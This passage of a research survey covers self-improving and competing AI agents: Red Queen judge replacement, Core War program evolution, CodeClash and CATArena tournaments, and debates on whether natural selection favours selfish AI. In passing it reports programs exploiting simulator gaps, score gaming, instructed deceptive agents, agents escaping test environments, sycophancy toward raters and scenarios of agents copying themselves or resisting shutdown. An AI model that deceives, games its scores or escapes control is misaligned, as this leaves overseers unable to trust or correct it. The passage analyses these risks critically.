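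| Record | Plain success rate | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The candidate with 70 successes in 100 tests beats the one with 8 in 10, because the distribution for 8 in 10 is wide and includes many rates not much above one half, whereas 100 tests leave less room for luck. The system considers only candidates with at least five results, to exclude even weaker records. The 95 per cent applies to a candidate considered on its own, and is too optimistic for one picked as the best of many noisy scores.

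### How much worse a new judge can be

Any estimate can be wrong, so a challenger may win even though it is worse than the judge it replaces. Iacob and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Suppose every estimate is within 0.03 of the judge's true score on the anchor. The argument then has three steps:

- The new judge's true score is at most 0.03 below its estimate.
- Its estimate is at least as high as the old judge's, because it won the comparison.
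- The old judge's estimate is at most 0.03 below its true score.

The new judge is therefore at most 0.06 worse than the old one. For example, if the old judge has a true score of 0.80 and an estimate of 0.77, a challenger with a true score of 0.75 and an estimate of 0.78 would replace it. The new judge is also at most 0.06 worse than the best candidate in the comparison, so small losses cannot accumulate over many replacements if earlier judges remain candidates.

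The cautious score is deliberately low, so an error of 0.03 is optimistic for it. A judge with 70 successes in 100 scores 0.62. If its true score is 0.70, the error is 0.08, and the guaranteed limit rises to 0.16. In practice the comparison may be better than this, because caution lowers the scores of candidates with similar records by similar amounts.

When the system tests every candidate judge on the whole anchor and compares exact scores, each new judge must score higher than the one it replaces. An anchor of 100 equally weighted examples therefore allows at most 100 replacements. But all these guarantees apply only to the anchor, and a judge that scores higher on it may still do worse on the work the agents produce.

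### Results on coding

The main comparison system combines hyperagents with the Huxley machine's search and keeps its evaluators fixed. The best Red Queen coder passed 82.1 per cent of held-out DeepSWE tasks, and the comparison system's best coder passed 75.0 per cent. Both used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The same model passed 68.8 per cent with a standard scaffold.

The two evolved coders passed 23 and 21 of the 28 held-out tasks. A difference of two tasks between one search and another is weak evidence that the method is better. The Red Queen coder also led at the medium and high settings, but on the same 28 tasks. On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7 and 69.9 per cent, a difference of three tasks out of 166.

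It is also doubtful that the changing judge produced the better DeepSWE coder. Iacob and colleagues found that every reviewer except the last gave the search "almost no signal", although they also say that the reviewer's verdicts steered it. The earlier reviewers accepted 82 to 100 per cent of the patches that failed the tests, and the winning coder appeared before the last reviewer took over. It is more plausible that edits meant to improve the reviewer also helped the coder, because most of the accepted code edits changed code that the two shared or changed both roles.

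Changing the test instead of the judge produced a better-replicated result. In five searches, the system began with a simulated robot walking on open ground and later added obstacles. Agents from these searches then wrote reward functions for a different task, jumping. They averaged 0.365, compared with 0.306 for agents from five searches that kept the open-ground walking task. All five searches with obstacles led to a robot that jumped, as did three of the other five.

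### What an AI panel can show

Each writer drafted 100 papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, and a panel of four AI reviewers scored the drafts. The table gives the percentage of each writer's drafts that the panel accepted.

| Reviewer | Comparison system's writer | Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's reviewing prompt | 1 | 5 |
| Reviewer from Hyperagents | 12 | 40 |
| Comparison system's reviewer | 64 | 86 |
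| Red Queen reviewer | 10 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 40.5 |

The Red Queen writer came from a search that used about five times as much computation, measured by the text the models processed, but a version from a search of about the same size scored 38.8 per cent. The panel includes a reviewer from the Red Queen search. Without that reviewer, the averages are 25.7 and 43.7 per cent, so the improvement does not depend on it.

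It is much harder to say whether the papers were good. The four reviewers accepted from 5 to 86 per cent of the same 100 papers, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are chosen. All four ran on GPT-5.5, the model that had written the papers, and may miss the same flaws it does. A reviewer that reads only the text cannot check whether an experiment took place or its results are real. The verdicts do show that the Red Queen writer became better at persuading several different AI reviewers, including some it had not faced during the search. That may reflect better papers, more convincing prose, or both.

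In a smaller experiment with a different model, when the reviewer stayed fixed, the writer improved until the reviewer accepted all 75 of its test papers. That reviewer was right about only 78 per cent of the human-written papers in the anchor, so a paper could persuade it without being good. Once every paper passes, the score cannot guide further improvement, regardless of the papers' quality.

The results on proofs raise a similar doubt. Three AI graders marked solutions to 20 olympiad problems, each out of 7. The best Red Queen prover (the agent that writes proofs) averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a pipeline that people had designed for such problems. Without the Red Queen grader's marks, the prover averaged 4.03 and the pipeline 4.08. All three graders gave the pipeline full marks on 11 problems. The Red Queen grader gave the prover full marks on 12, while the other two gave it full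 marks on eight and nine. The prover may have learned to write proofs that its own grader marks highly. Or that grader may have recognised correct proofs that the others missed, since it agreed with human marks more often than they did. People would have to check the disputed proofs to settle this.

### Judges selected against what their predecessors accepted

AI reviewers can be too generous to AI writing. The comparison system's reviewer accepted AI-generated papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. To counter this, the Red Queen system collects the AI-generated papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. It produces reviewers with different code and instructions and selects among them, without retraining any weights.

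In this stage, half of a reviewer's score comes from its accuracy on human papers that conferences accepted, a quarter from its accuracy on rejected human papers, and a quarter from the share of the collected AI papers it rejects. Suppose a lenient reviewer correctly judges 80 per cent of both the accepted and the rejected human papers and rejects 30 per cent of the AI papers. Suppose a stricter reviewer correctly judges 70 per cent of the accepted human papers and 85 per cent of the rejected ones, and rejects 90 per cent of the AI papers.

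lenient reviewer = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.675

stricter reviewer = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.7875

The stricter reviewer wins, although its average accuracy on human papers is 77.5 per cent rather than 80. The actual search also selected a stricter but less accurate reviewer. It judged 80 per cent of held-out human papers correctly, compared with 88 per cent for the comparison system's reviewer. It accepted 32 per cent of those papers and about 30 per cent of AI-generated ones.

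Iacob and colleagues describe this reviewer as equally strict on human and AI work. Equal acceptance rates would be fair only if the two groups of papers were equally good, which nobody checked. The method also treats the old reviewer's acceptance of any AI paper as a mistake. If some of those papers deserved acceptance, the system rewards later reviewers for rejecting good work.

### When nobody has supplied the right answers

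Without an anchor, the system would have no sound way to choose between judges. Choosing the judge that gave agents the highest scores would select the most lenient one, and choosing the judge that rejected the most would select one that rejected everything. Choosing the judge that agreed most with other AI judges would reward mistakes they all made. Agents and judges could then adapt to each other so that scores rose from epoch to epoch while the work got no better, much as two of Schmidhuber's competing learners could both record success without either improving.

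Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that judges can drift if their anchor is weak, noisy or biased, and that even a good anchor limits them to its own standard. For example, conference decisions partly reflect the tastes of particular reviewers, so a judge that matched those decisions perfectly would copy those tastes too.

The DeepSWE run shows that a judge can also improve on the anchor without becoming useful in the search. Over the first three replacements, the seated reviewer's score on the labelled patches rose from 0.03 to 0.22, but these reviewers still accepted nearly every patch the coders produced. The last reviewer, which scored 0.48, rejected 79 per cent of the failing patches it judged, but also 65 per cent of the passing ones.

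The researchers could discover this because DeepSWE has tests that identify which patches work. Papers have no such tests, so people would have to grade a sample of the newest drafts in each epoch, preferably without knowing which system wrote them. Iacob and colleagues scored the papers and proofs only with automated panels.

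## Language models that revise code to beat an opponent, 2025 to 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors rewrite their own code to score better on a set of tasks. In another group of experiments, begun in 2025, a language model writes a program that plays against other programs, then revises it so that it wins more often. The model's weights and the code that runs it stay fixed. The competing programs are self-modifying mostly in the loose sense, because the model edits them.

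### Evolving champions in Core War

Digital Red Queen, which Kumar and colleagues published in January 2026, returns to Core War. The system starts with one program and uses a language model to evolve a second that beats it. In each later round, it evolves a new program that does well against all the previous ones, which stay unchanged.

Each round is a search through many candidates, which the system keeps in a grid. One axis is the number of processes a program starts, and the other is the amount of memory it uses. The search repeats four steps:

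1. It picks a program at random from the grid.
2. The language model edits a copy of that program, aiming to improve it.
3. The new program fights the earlier champions 20 times from random starting positions. The system records its average score, its processes and its memory use.
4. The new program goes into the cell that matches its behaviour, if that cell is empty or holds a program with a lower score.

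A program that starts one process never competes for a place with one that starts thousands, so an unusual design can survive while it is still weak. When the researchers put all candidates into a single cell, which kept only the best one, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

The language model is GPT-4.1 mini, as larger models did not do significantly better in early trials. GPT-4.1 mini receives a manual for Core War's language and the program it has to edit, but no battle results, so all adaptation to opponents comes from selection. A program can overwrite its own instructions during a battle, as Core War programs always could, but GPT-4.1 mini itself does not change.

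Some programs also exploited gaps in the simulator, for instance by making numbers grow extremely large. The researchers had to add code to deal with this.

### How a battle is scored

In a battle between N programs, the system awards N points at a constant rate from start to finish, and the programs still running at each moment share them equally.

A duel is therefore worth 2 points. If the loser dies halfway through, the two programs get 0.5 each for the first half and the survivor gets 1 point for the second, so the final scores are 1.5 and 0.5. If the loser dies after a tenth of the battle, the scores are 1.9 and 0.1, so a program scores more the sooner it kills its opponent. If both programs survive to the end, each scores 1.

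The score depends on which programs are alive, regardless of which ones did the killing. In a battle of four, a program that hides while the other three destroy one another by the halfway point scores 2.5, the same as if it had killed all three itself. Hiding is less useful in a duel, where it earns a draw unless the opponent crashes on its own.

### Specialists and generalists

As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues ran one round against each of 294 human-written programs, with a thousand steps of search per opponent. The table compares the results with those of programs the language model wrote without search.

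| Programs tested | Result against the 294 human programs |
|---|---|
| One unevolved program, on average | Beats 1.7% |
| Eight unevolved programs together | At least one beats 22.1% |
| 294 evolved specialists together | At least one beats 89.1%, and at least one beats or ties 96.3% |
| One evolved specialist, on average | Beats or ties 27.9% |

The 96.3 per cent is impressive but easy to misread, because a human program counts as matched if any of the 294 specialists at least ties with it, and one of those specialists evolved specifically to beat it. The figure also combines the results of 294 programs, while the 22.1 per cent combines those of only eight. The last row better shows how good any one program became, and it suggests that most specialists had learned to exploit a particular opponent.

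The champions became more general on average over the rounds, whether the search used only the latest champion as an opponent or several earlier ones. The researchers started 96 runs from different human programs and tested the champions in duels with 317 human programs that had played no part in the search. They measured generality as the share of these programs that a champion beat or tied. One evolved program, which the researchers chose as an example of a strong result, beat 254 of the 317 and tied with another 14.

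A likely reason is that a trick that works against one opponent helps less when there are ten. Even when new programs faced only the latest champion, that champion was different every round, so a program's winning ancestors had faced a variety of opponents.

### Similar results from different code

Over the rounds, champions from the 96 runs also came to behave more alike, while their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues described each champion's behaviour by its scores against the 317 human-written programs, and its code by an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. They compare this convergence to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals.

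Behaviour also changed less from round to round within a run, partly because of the method. The newest champion is one of two opponents in the second round but one of ten by the tenth, so adding it makes less difference to what the next program has to beat. This does not explain why separate runs converge, which the researchers found surprising.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because "behaviour" here means a row of results, and two programs with quite different tactics can have similar results. Once champions beat most of the human programs, further improvement is bound to make their rows more alike. The trend was also slow and appeared only when the researchers pooled many runs. They fitted a logarithmic curve, on which the runs converge as much between rounds 10 and 100 as between rounds 1 and 10.

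The effect on cycles was much larger. Their number fell by 77 per cent when the search considered the last ten champions instead of only the latest. This fits the theory of fictitious play, since a program that has to beat only the latest champion can still lose to older ones.

### Predicting strength from source code

Measuring one program's generality takes 317 duels of up to 80,000 steps each, so Kumar and colleagues tried to predict it from the source code alone by fitting a linear formula to the embeddings.

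On programs that had not been used to fit the formula, the predictions accounted for 46.1 per cent of the variance in generality (R² = 0.461). The typical error was about 27 per cent smaller than it would have been from always guessing the average. An embedding from a smaller network did nearly as well, with an R² of 0.442.

The predictor is too inaccurate to replace the battles, but it might be good enough to discard poor candidates before running them. It is more accurate than one might expect in a game where changing a single instruction can reverse the outcome. The researchers did not use it in the search, so these programs competed without any prediction of how they would do.

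### Letting the model decide what is new

Digital Red Queen built on *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), which used language models to write the code for both sides of a contest. Dharna, Lu and Clune tested the system mainly on a simulated chase between a pursuer and an evader. The language model receives the code for both sides and the result of a chase, and rewrites the evader. It then does the same for the pursuer, and the cycle repeats.

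The simplest version keeps one program for each side. A second version ignores performance and collects programs that differ from one another. The third seeks both performance and diversity, and Dharna and colleagues found it the most effective overall. When the model writes a new program, the system finds the most similar ones in that side's archive and asks the model whether the new one is really different. If so, it joins the archive; otherwise it competes with its nearest neighbour, and only the better of the two stays.

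This avoids having to choose the axes of a grid in advance. A designer who sorts programs by processes and memory use will miss a new idea that differs in some other way, whereas a language model may recognise it. But the system finds neighbours by comparing embeddings of the code, and Digital Red Queen shows that code can stay varied while results converge. An archive built this way could therefore fill up with programs that have different code but play much the same.

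The simplest version and the combined one both produced strategies that beat strong human-designed ones. The programs used methods from several areas of computer science, including searching ahead through possible moves. Some had their own learning rule and improved over a series of chases. Those programs changed themselves at the shallowest depth, by adjusting stored numbers, while the language model rewrote the rest of their code. A second test used the same approach to attack a language model's defences and repair the weaknesses the attacks found.

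### How a CodeClash tournament works

In CodeClash, which Yang and colleagues introduced in November 2025 and have since revised, both sides keep changing their code and can study earlier contests. Each tournament has 15 rounds, each with an edit phase and a contest phase. In the edit phase, every model can issue up to 30 commands to read, test and change its own files. In the contest phase, the resulting programs play each other, often hundreds or thousands of times. The logs then go into each model's files before the next round.

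The files are also the model's only memory between edit phases. If it finds that its program loses when short of food, it has to record that in the files or discover it again later. It normally cannot see its opponent's code.

Eight models played each other in six games, including Core War, poker and BattleSnake, in which snakes try to outlast one another on a grid. Each of the 28 pairs played 10 tournaments per game, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, winning 69.9 per cent of its tournaments, but came only fourth in poker. All eight models date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

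### Losing streaks

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 per cent of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. OpenAI's o3 won 65 per cent overall and 26 per cent after a loss. After five losses in a row, Sonnet won the next round less than 15 per cent of the time, and every other model won less than 10 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot rethink a strategy once it fails.

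They may be right, but these figures exaggerate the problem, because rounds that follow a loss are more often against strong opponents. Suppose a model wins 95 per cent of rounds against one opponent and 45 per cent against another, and no round affects the next. If it plays both equally often, it wins 70 per cent overall. But eleven in twelve of its losses are against the stronger opponent, so it wins only 49 per cent of the rounds that follow a loss, even though losing doesn't change how well it plays. The drop would be larger with more lopsided pairings, and most of the games did produce lopsided tournaments. A better measure would compare rounds after a win with rounds after a loss against the same opponent in the same game.

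The models' working habits are stronger evidence that they adapted badly. The researchers had GPT-5 examine what each model did before changing its program, and checked its judgements on 100 samples against those of three people, who agreed with it on 88 to 94 per cent, depending on the question. In more than 65 per cent of rounds, each model except the two Claude models made edits that nothing it had read or tested could justify. Many read only the first lines of a log and missed the point where the game was decided. In 46 per cent of BattleSnake rounds, Sonnet made unsupported claims about why it had lost. Across all games, it tested its changes in 56 per cent of rounds, more than any other model, compared with about one in five for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

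More than 80 per cent of the models' commands worked, and after a failed command the next one usually succeeded. The models had more trouble deciding what to change and checking whether the change had helped.

### Growing disorder

In CodeClash, the number of files rose almost in a straight line from the first round to the last, whereas human programmers usually stop adding many files once a project has taken shape. Sonnet created more than 30 files per tournament and never used 18 of them after the round in which it made them. In one BattleSnake tournament it created 52 files, including 13 whose names began with "analyze_". Most of those 13 did the same job on different logs.

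It is unclear whether the clutter hurt the models' results. Sonnet produced some of the most clutter and won most often, while o3, which created fewer than five files per tournament, came third. Fifteen rounds may be too few for clutter to affect the outcome.

The programs also became less alike. Yang and colleagues measured how similar a model's programs were across ten BattleSnake tournaments against the same opponent, with identical code scoring 1. The average similarity of GPT-5's programs fell from 0.409 in the first round to 0.163 in the last. They call this creativity, but a series of poorly justified edits would also make programs drift apart. Unlike Digital Red Queen, which compared results as well as code, this test compared only code, so it cannot show whether the programs played differently.

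In Core War, the lead changed more often with six players than with two, partly because there were more possible winners. On average, winners took 28.6 per cent of the points in six-player tournaments, where an equal share would be 16.7 per cent, and 78.0 per cent in duels, where an equal share would be 50 per cent. Relative to an equal share, the six-player winners were slightly further ahead than the winners of duels.

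### One expert program and a ladder of 264

CodeClash's results on how the models compare with people seem contradictory. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against a program written by a human expert. In another, GPT-5 mini reached rank 260 out of 264 human-written Core War programs.

The second test, the ladder, ranks human-written programs from weakest to strongest. A model starts with the code of the weakest one and faces the others in order, playing seven rounds against each and keeping its code from one opponent to the next. To advance, it must win the last round and enough of the others. Yang and colleagues give the threshold as a majority in one place and as at least three rounds in another. The climb ends at the first failure, and the score is the best of five attempts.

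Both results can be true. At rank 260, GPT-5 mini had passed all but the last few human programs. No model finished the ladder, so the very best human programs remained unbeaten, as the single expert program had. The ladder is also a much easier test. By rank 260, GPT-5 mini had played about 1,800 rounds, compared with 15 in a normal tournament. Its opponents never adapted, and it had to beat only one at a time. A program just adjusted to beat the 260th opponent might lose to the 100th, much as Digital Red Queen's specialists lost to most programs they had not faced.

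The ladder scores are harder to reconcile with CodeClash's own ratings. The table shows the four models that have both. A model rated 400 points above another should win about 10 tournaments against it for every one it loses.

| Model | Core War rating | Core War ladder (of 264) | RobotRumble rating | RobotRumble ladder (of 58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 205 | 1423 | 43 |
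| GPT-5 | 1199 | 201 | 1293 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 233 | 1044 | 54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260 | 1092 | 57 |

The two rankings are close to opposite for these four models, although Yang and colleagues describe them as broadly consistent. In each game, the ladder reverses the order of five of the six pairs of models. GPT-5 mini has the lowest Core War rating of all eight models and the highest ladder score. According to the ratings, Sonnet should beat it in about 98 per cent of Core War tournaments.

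One possible explanation is that the ladder rewards steadiness. Most climbs ended because the model lost the seventh round despite winning enough of the earlier ones, so one bad edit at the wrong time could end a climb. Sonnet usually changed more than 400 lines per round, which gave it many chances to break working code. The editing tools are probably not the cause, since giving three of the models more elaborate ones changed their ladder scores by at most two places. Whatever the cause, beating a fixed program seems to take different skills from beating a rival that is also changing.

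### Separating improvement from a change of opponents

A model's win rate in CodeClash can rise because its program got better or because its opponent's got worse. *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by playing every version of every program against all the others, including those from earlier and later rounds, so each version is scored against the same collection of opponents.

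They measure improvement as the slope of the straight line that best fits an agent's scores over four rounds. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 give a slope of 0.14 per round. The fitted slope is less sensitive to one bad round than the difference between the first and last scores, which here is 0.5 over three steps, or 0.17 per round.

The agents wrote programs for chess, bridge, Texas hold'em poker and Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row. Strong first programs did not reliably lead to further improvement. An agent using Claude 4 started with a win rate of 0.90 at chess, then lost 0.061 per round on the overall measure, while one using Gemini 2.5 Pro started at 0.25 in Gomoku and gained 0.156 per round. Scores often went up and down because agents replaced good strategies with worse ones.

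Fu and colleagues conclude that the ability to improve code is separate from the ability to write a good first version, but their evidence is limited. An agent that already wins 90 per cent of its games has little room to gain, which would weaken the link between initial performance and later gains even if better programmers were also better at improving. Each slope also comes from a single series of four rounds. When the researchers repeated the first two rounds four times, the agents' rankings stayed much the same, but this check did not cover the later rounds.

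The agents' scores moved closer together over time in hold'em and bridge, but in chess they spread apart and the average fell. For hold'em, the correlation between the round number and the spread of scores was −0.81, but with only four rounds, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in five. When the researchers extended Gomoku to seven rounds, most of the improvement came before the fourth, and the ranking then stabilized.

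### Whether seeing the rival's code helps

CATArena also gives agents every rival's code after each round, which may explain why scores in some games converge. Two agents abandoned their own hold'em programs and copied a competitor's. Another studied how the leading programs bet, then replaced its simple betting formula with a strategy that took account of its opponents.

Fu and colleagues tested whether the code helped by comparing second versions that agents wrote with and without it. The table gives these versions' scores in Gomoku.

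| Agent's model | First version | Second version, own logs only | Second version, rivals' code too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.814 | 0.520 | 0.951 |
| DeepSeek | 0.363 | 0.265 | 0.333 |
| Doubao | 0.716 | 0.039 | 0.598 |
| Gemini | 0.225 | 0.794 | 0.118 |
| GPT | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.020 |
| Qwen | 0.833 | 0.814 | 0.618 |

Only Claude used the rivals' code to improve on its first version. Three of the six agents did worse with the code than without it, and the performance of GPT's program collapsed. Changes this large after a single edit suggest that the results also depended partly on luck in how a model wrote its next version. They show the programs' volatility at least as clearly as the value of a rival's code.

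CodeClash ran a version of this test with similarly puzzling results. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a copy of their opponent's code from the previous round. GPT-5 looked at the code in only 12.8 per cent of rounds, yet its share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points to 74.6 per cent. Sonnet looked in 99.3 per cent of rounds and won 53.2 per cent, slightly less than without the code. Gemini looked in about half, and its share of wins fell by 5.5 points to 22.7 per cent.

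Each model played only 20 tournaments under these conditions, so differences of this size may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues call the game Core War in one place and Halite, a contest for resources, in another. The scores fit Halite better, since GPT-5 was already ahead of Sonnet in that game but far behind it in Core War. Whichever game it was, having the opponent's code did not guarantee that a model could find a weakness in it.

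### Programs that read each other

In these tests, the language model reads the rival's code between rounds. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) also gives each program its opponent's current code as an input, so that the program can read it and decide how to play. Earlier theoretical work on program equilibrium used this setting with programs designed by people. Here a language model writes each program and can revise it over ten rounds, after seeing the opponent's previous version and the results.

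| System | Opponents | What the model sees before it edits |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Self-Play, simplest version | The other side's current program | Both programs and the result |
| Digital Red Queen | Earlier champions, which no longer change | The program it is editing |
| CodeClash | Other models' programs, revised every round | Its own files and the contest logs |
| CATArena | Other agents' programs, revised every round | Logs, rankings and everyone's code |
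| Open-source games | One other model's program, revised every round | The opponent's previous code and the results |

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models can predict what a program will do. They gave the models 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. They could check each answer by running the program. To rule out clues from names and comments, they repeated the test with comments removed and strategy names hidden, and again with every name in the code scrambled.

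OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6 per cent of the time on the original code, 88.0 per cent with the strategies' names hidden and 84.2 per cent with everything scrambled. It was evidently following the logic and not just recognising famous strategies. Asking models to reason step by step made a large difference to some of them, raising Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict.

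This prediction was easy, though, because the partner never reacts. In a contest between two programs that read each other, each one's behavior depends on the other, and both may change before the next round. A model that can follow code reasonably well may still fail to predict what the two programs will do.

For the contests, the researchers used one model, Kimi K2, and gave each agent one of three instructions: only maximise its own score, do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or deceive whenever it helped. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player earns a point by taking a coin of their own colour, but taking one of the opponent's coins takes two points from the opponent, so both do better if they leave each other's coins alone.

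The agents with different aims wrote recognisably different programs. Those with the cooperative aim relied mostly on defences against exploitation and accounted for most of the direct imitation. Only those with the deceptive aim used feints, and they also tried to exploit their opponents most often. The paper describes deceptive strategies as emergent, which is only partly right, because the instructions asked for deception and the model only had to work out how to deceive. In both games, the deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents, who could read the previous version of the code and prepare for it.

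## Whether competition selects for dangerous agents, 2019 to 2026

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's deceptive agents were following instructions. It would be more worrying if competition favoured deception, or resistance to human control, even when nobody asked for it. The main argument that this might happen is based on comparing the spread of AI agents to natural selection. Philosophers and biologists disagree about how well the comparison holds, and experiments since 2025 have tested parts of it.

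### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. By this he means that they will behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. The argument has five steps:

1. AI agents differ from one another.
2. New agents resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt or imitate what already exists.
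3. Some agents spread more than others.
4. The traits that help an agent spread include harmful ones, such as deceiving its users or being hard to switch off.
5. Agents will change so quickly, especially once they modify themselves, that people will not be able to correct the result.

The biologist Richard Lewontin argued that natural selection occurs when individuals vary, pass on their traits, and reproduce at different rates because of those traits. These conditions don't depend on DNA, and AI meets them easily, since companies build on existing models and drop the ones that do badly. The dispute is mostly about whether selection favors harmful traits and how fast it acts.

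Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and can also break the law undetected, so it will sometimes earn more. If other companies copy the agent that earns more, they copy its weaker rule too. The rule can spread without anyone intending it, as parasites did in Tierra.

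*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that such a drastic conclusion needed a formal model, of which biology and economics have many. Even in a very simple model, much depends on speed. Suppose 1 per cent of agents cut corners and leave 10 per cent more copies per generation than the rest. The ratio of corner-cutters to other agents then grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation, and corner-cutters become the majority after about 48 generations.

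Suppose that inspectors remove nine in ten corner-cutters once a month. If a generation takes a week, the ratio of corner-cutters to the rest grows by a factor of about 1.5 between inspections and then falls to a tenth of that, so the trait dies out. If a generation takes a day, the ratio grows about 17-fold between inspections. After each inspection it is still 1.7 times what it was a month earlier, so the trait keeps spreading. But the model only assumes that cutting corners gives an advantage and that inspectors never speed up, and critics of the argument reject assumptions like these.

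### Breeding and wild evolution

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but reply that the conditions are so minimal that farm animals meet them too. Farmers choose which animals breed, and have often chosen docile ones. Genes for docility are "selfish" in the technical sense that they promote their own copying, but they don't make a sheep domineering. Likewise, an accounting program that spreads because it does accounts well need not be inclined to deceive anyone. Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that he says an agent that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly. This makes it easy to miss the difference between selfishness in the technical sense and a tendency to dominate or deceive.

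Boudry and Friederich also argue that the more foresight guides a process of change, the less it resembles natural selection. Biological evolution mostly works through small, undirected variations passed from parent to offspring, while engineers can redesign a system from scratch or borrow ideas from unrelated systems.

The forum post *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training a model to breeding dogs. Breeders selected dogs for good behaviour in the places where the dogs lived, not for leaving as many descendants as possible. The post argues that training similarly gives a model habits that suit its training situations, not a general drive to maximise reward. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because dog breeders start with an animal whose basic nature they know, while developers know much less about what else changes in a model when they select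 for one trait.

In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reframed this disagreement in *Evolvable AI* as a distinction between two kinds of scenario. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from the open environment. The three researchers fear the ecosystem scenario. Their main recommendation, according to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that humans keep complete and centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

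Boudry and Friederich argue that borrowing and redesign weaken the analogy with natural selection, while Müller and colleagues argue that they make AI evolution faster, because a system could improve by design and pass on what it had learned. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes one way this might happen, in which a language model works out what it needs to survive and copy itself, then finds the code. Both points can be true, because foresight makes change less Darwinian, but whether it makes change safer depends on whose aims guide it. The comparison with a farmer no longer fits once an agent plans its own modifications.

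There is more agreement about what would happen if people lost control of AI copying. Boudry and Friederich say that AIs that "go feral", reproducing and competing without supervision, could gravely endanger human societies. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfishness and aggression in software as well as in living things. He considers it a firmer basis for concern than the better-known argument that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to preserve itself. An agent that escapes its test environment, as some did in 2026, is a step closer to going feral, but it would still have to find computing power, copy itself and avoid removal.

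### What developers select for

Even if developers still control the copying of agents, they may not be free to choose safe ones. Hendrycks argues that competition has already pushed developers to give up safety properties. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. The learning systems that replaced such programs perform better and do far more, but even their designers understand them poorly. This change is good evidence that developers will give up understanding for performance, but weaker evidence that they would accept an agent that deceives its owner, since most buyers would consider that a defect.

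Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, and argue that ruthless market competition differs from blind selection. The aviation comparison works best where failures are visible. Competition can favour safety in aviation because a plane crash is public and costs the manufacturer sales. But an AI sales agent that exaggerates may harm customers who never find out, and its owner keeps the profit.

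Developers can also select for the wrong thing by mistake. Breeders selected some show dogs for flat faces and produced animals that struggle to breathe. Hendrycks argues that something similar can happen when developers train models to tell the truth. People reward answers they believe are true, so where they are mistaken, a model does better by agreeing with them. The same problem appears in self-modifying code, where some versions of the Self-Taught Optimizer scored over 1,000 per cent.

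In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that strongly self-modifying agents lose their usefulness as ordinary AI services improve. A service does a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, and developers can use other services to improve it. AI progress can therefore speed up without any single agent that rewrites itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine partly supports Drexler's argument. The improvements it found still helped when used with a newer language model, so a company could run the search in a laboratory and sell only the result. But some agents are useful because they keep changing after they leave the laboratory. For example, an assistant that remembers what worked for a customer is more useful than one that starts afresh every day. Drexler's argument is also about what people need, so it gives little indication of what a self-modifying agent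 would do if somebody built one.

### Failures that arise between agents

A group of agents can cause harm even if selection hasn't made any of them selfish. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures among agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents that want the same thing get in each other's way, like two self-driving cars that each wait for the other. In conflict, agents have different aims and end up with a worse result than they could have agreed on. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

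Selection pressure is only one of the report's seven risk factors. Others include unstable dynamics, networks that spread errors from agent to agent, and groups that behave in ways no single member does. The 2010 flash crash, an example of unstable dynamics, involved programs with fixed rules.

Collusion fits poorly with the selection argument, which treats competition as the source of danger. The pricing programs studied by Calvano and colleagues did harm by competing too little. Whether making agents more cooperative helps therefore depends on whom they cooperate with.

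### Models trained to win an audience

The best-known experiment on competition and honesty is by El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. Training used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for each task, and worked as follows:

1. The model writes two messages based on the same description, biography or article.
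2. Twenty simulated readers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, comment on both messages and choose one.
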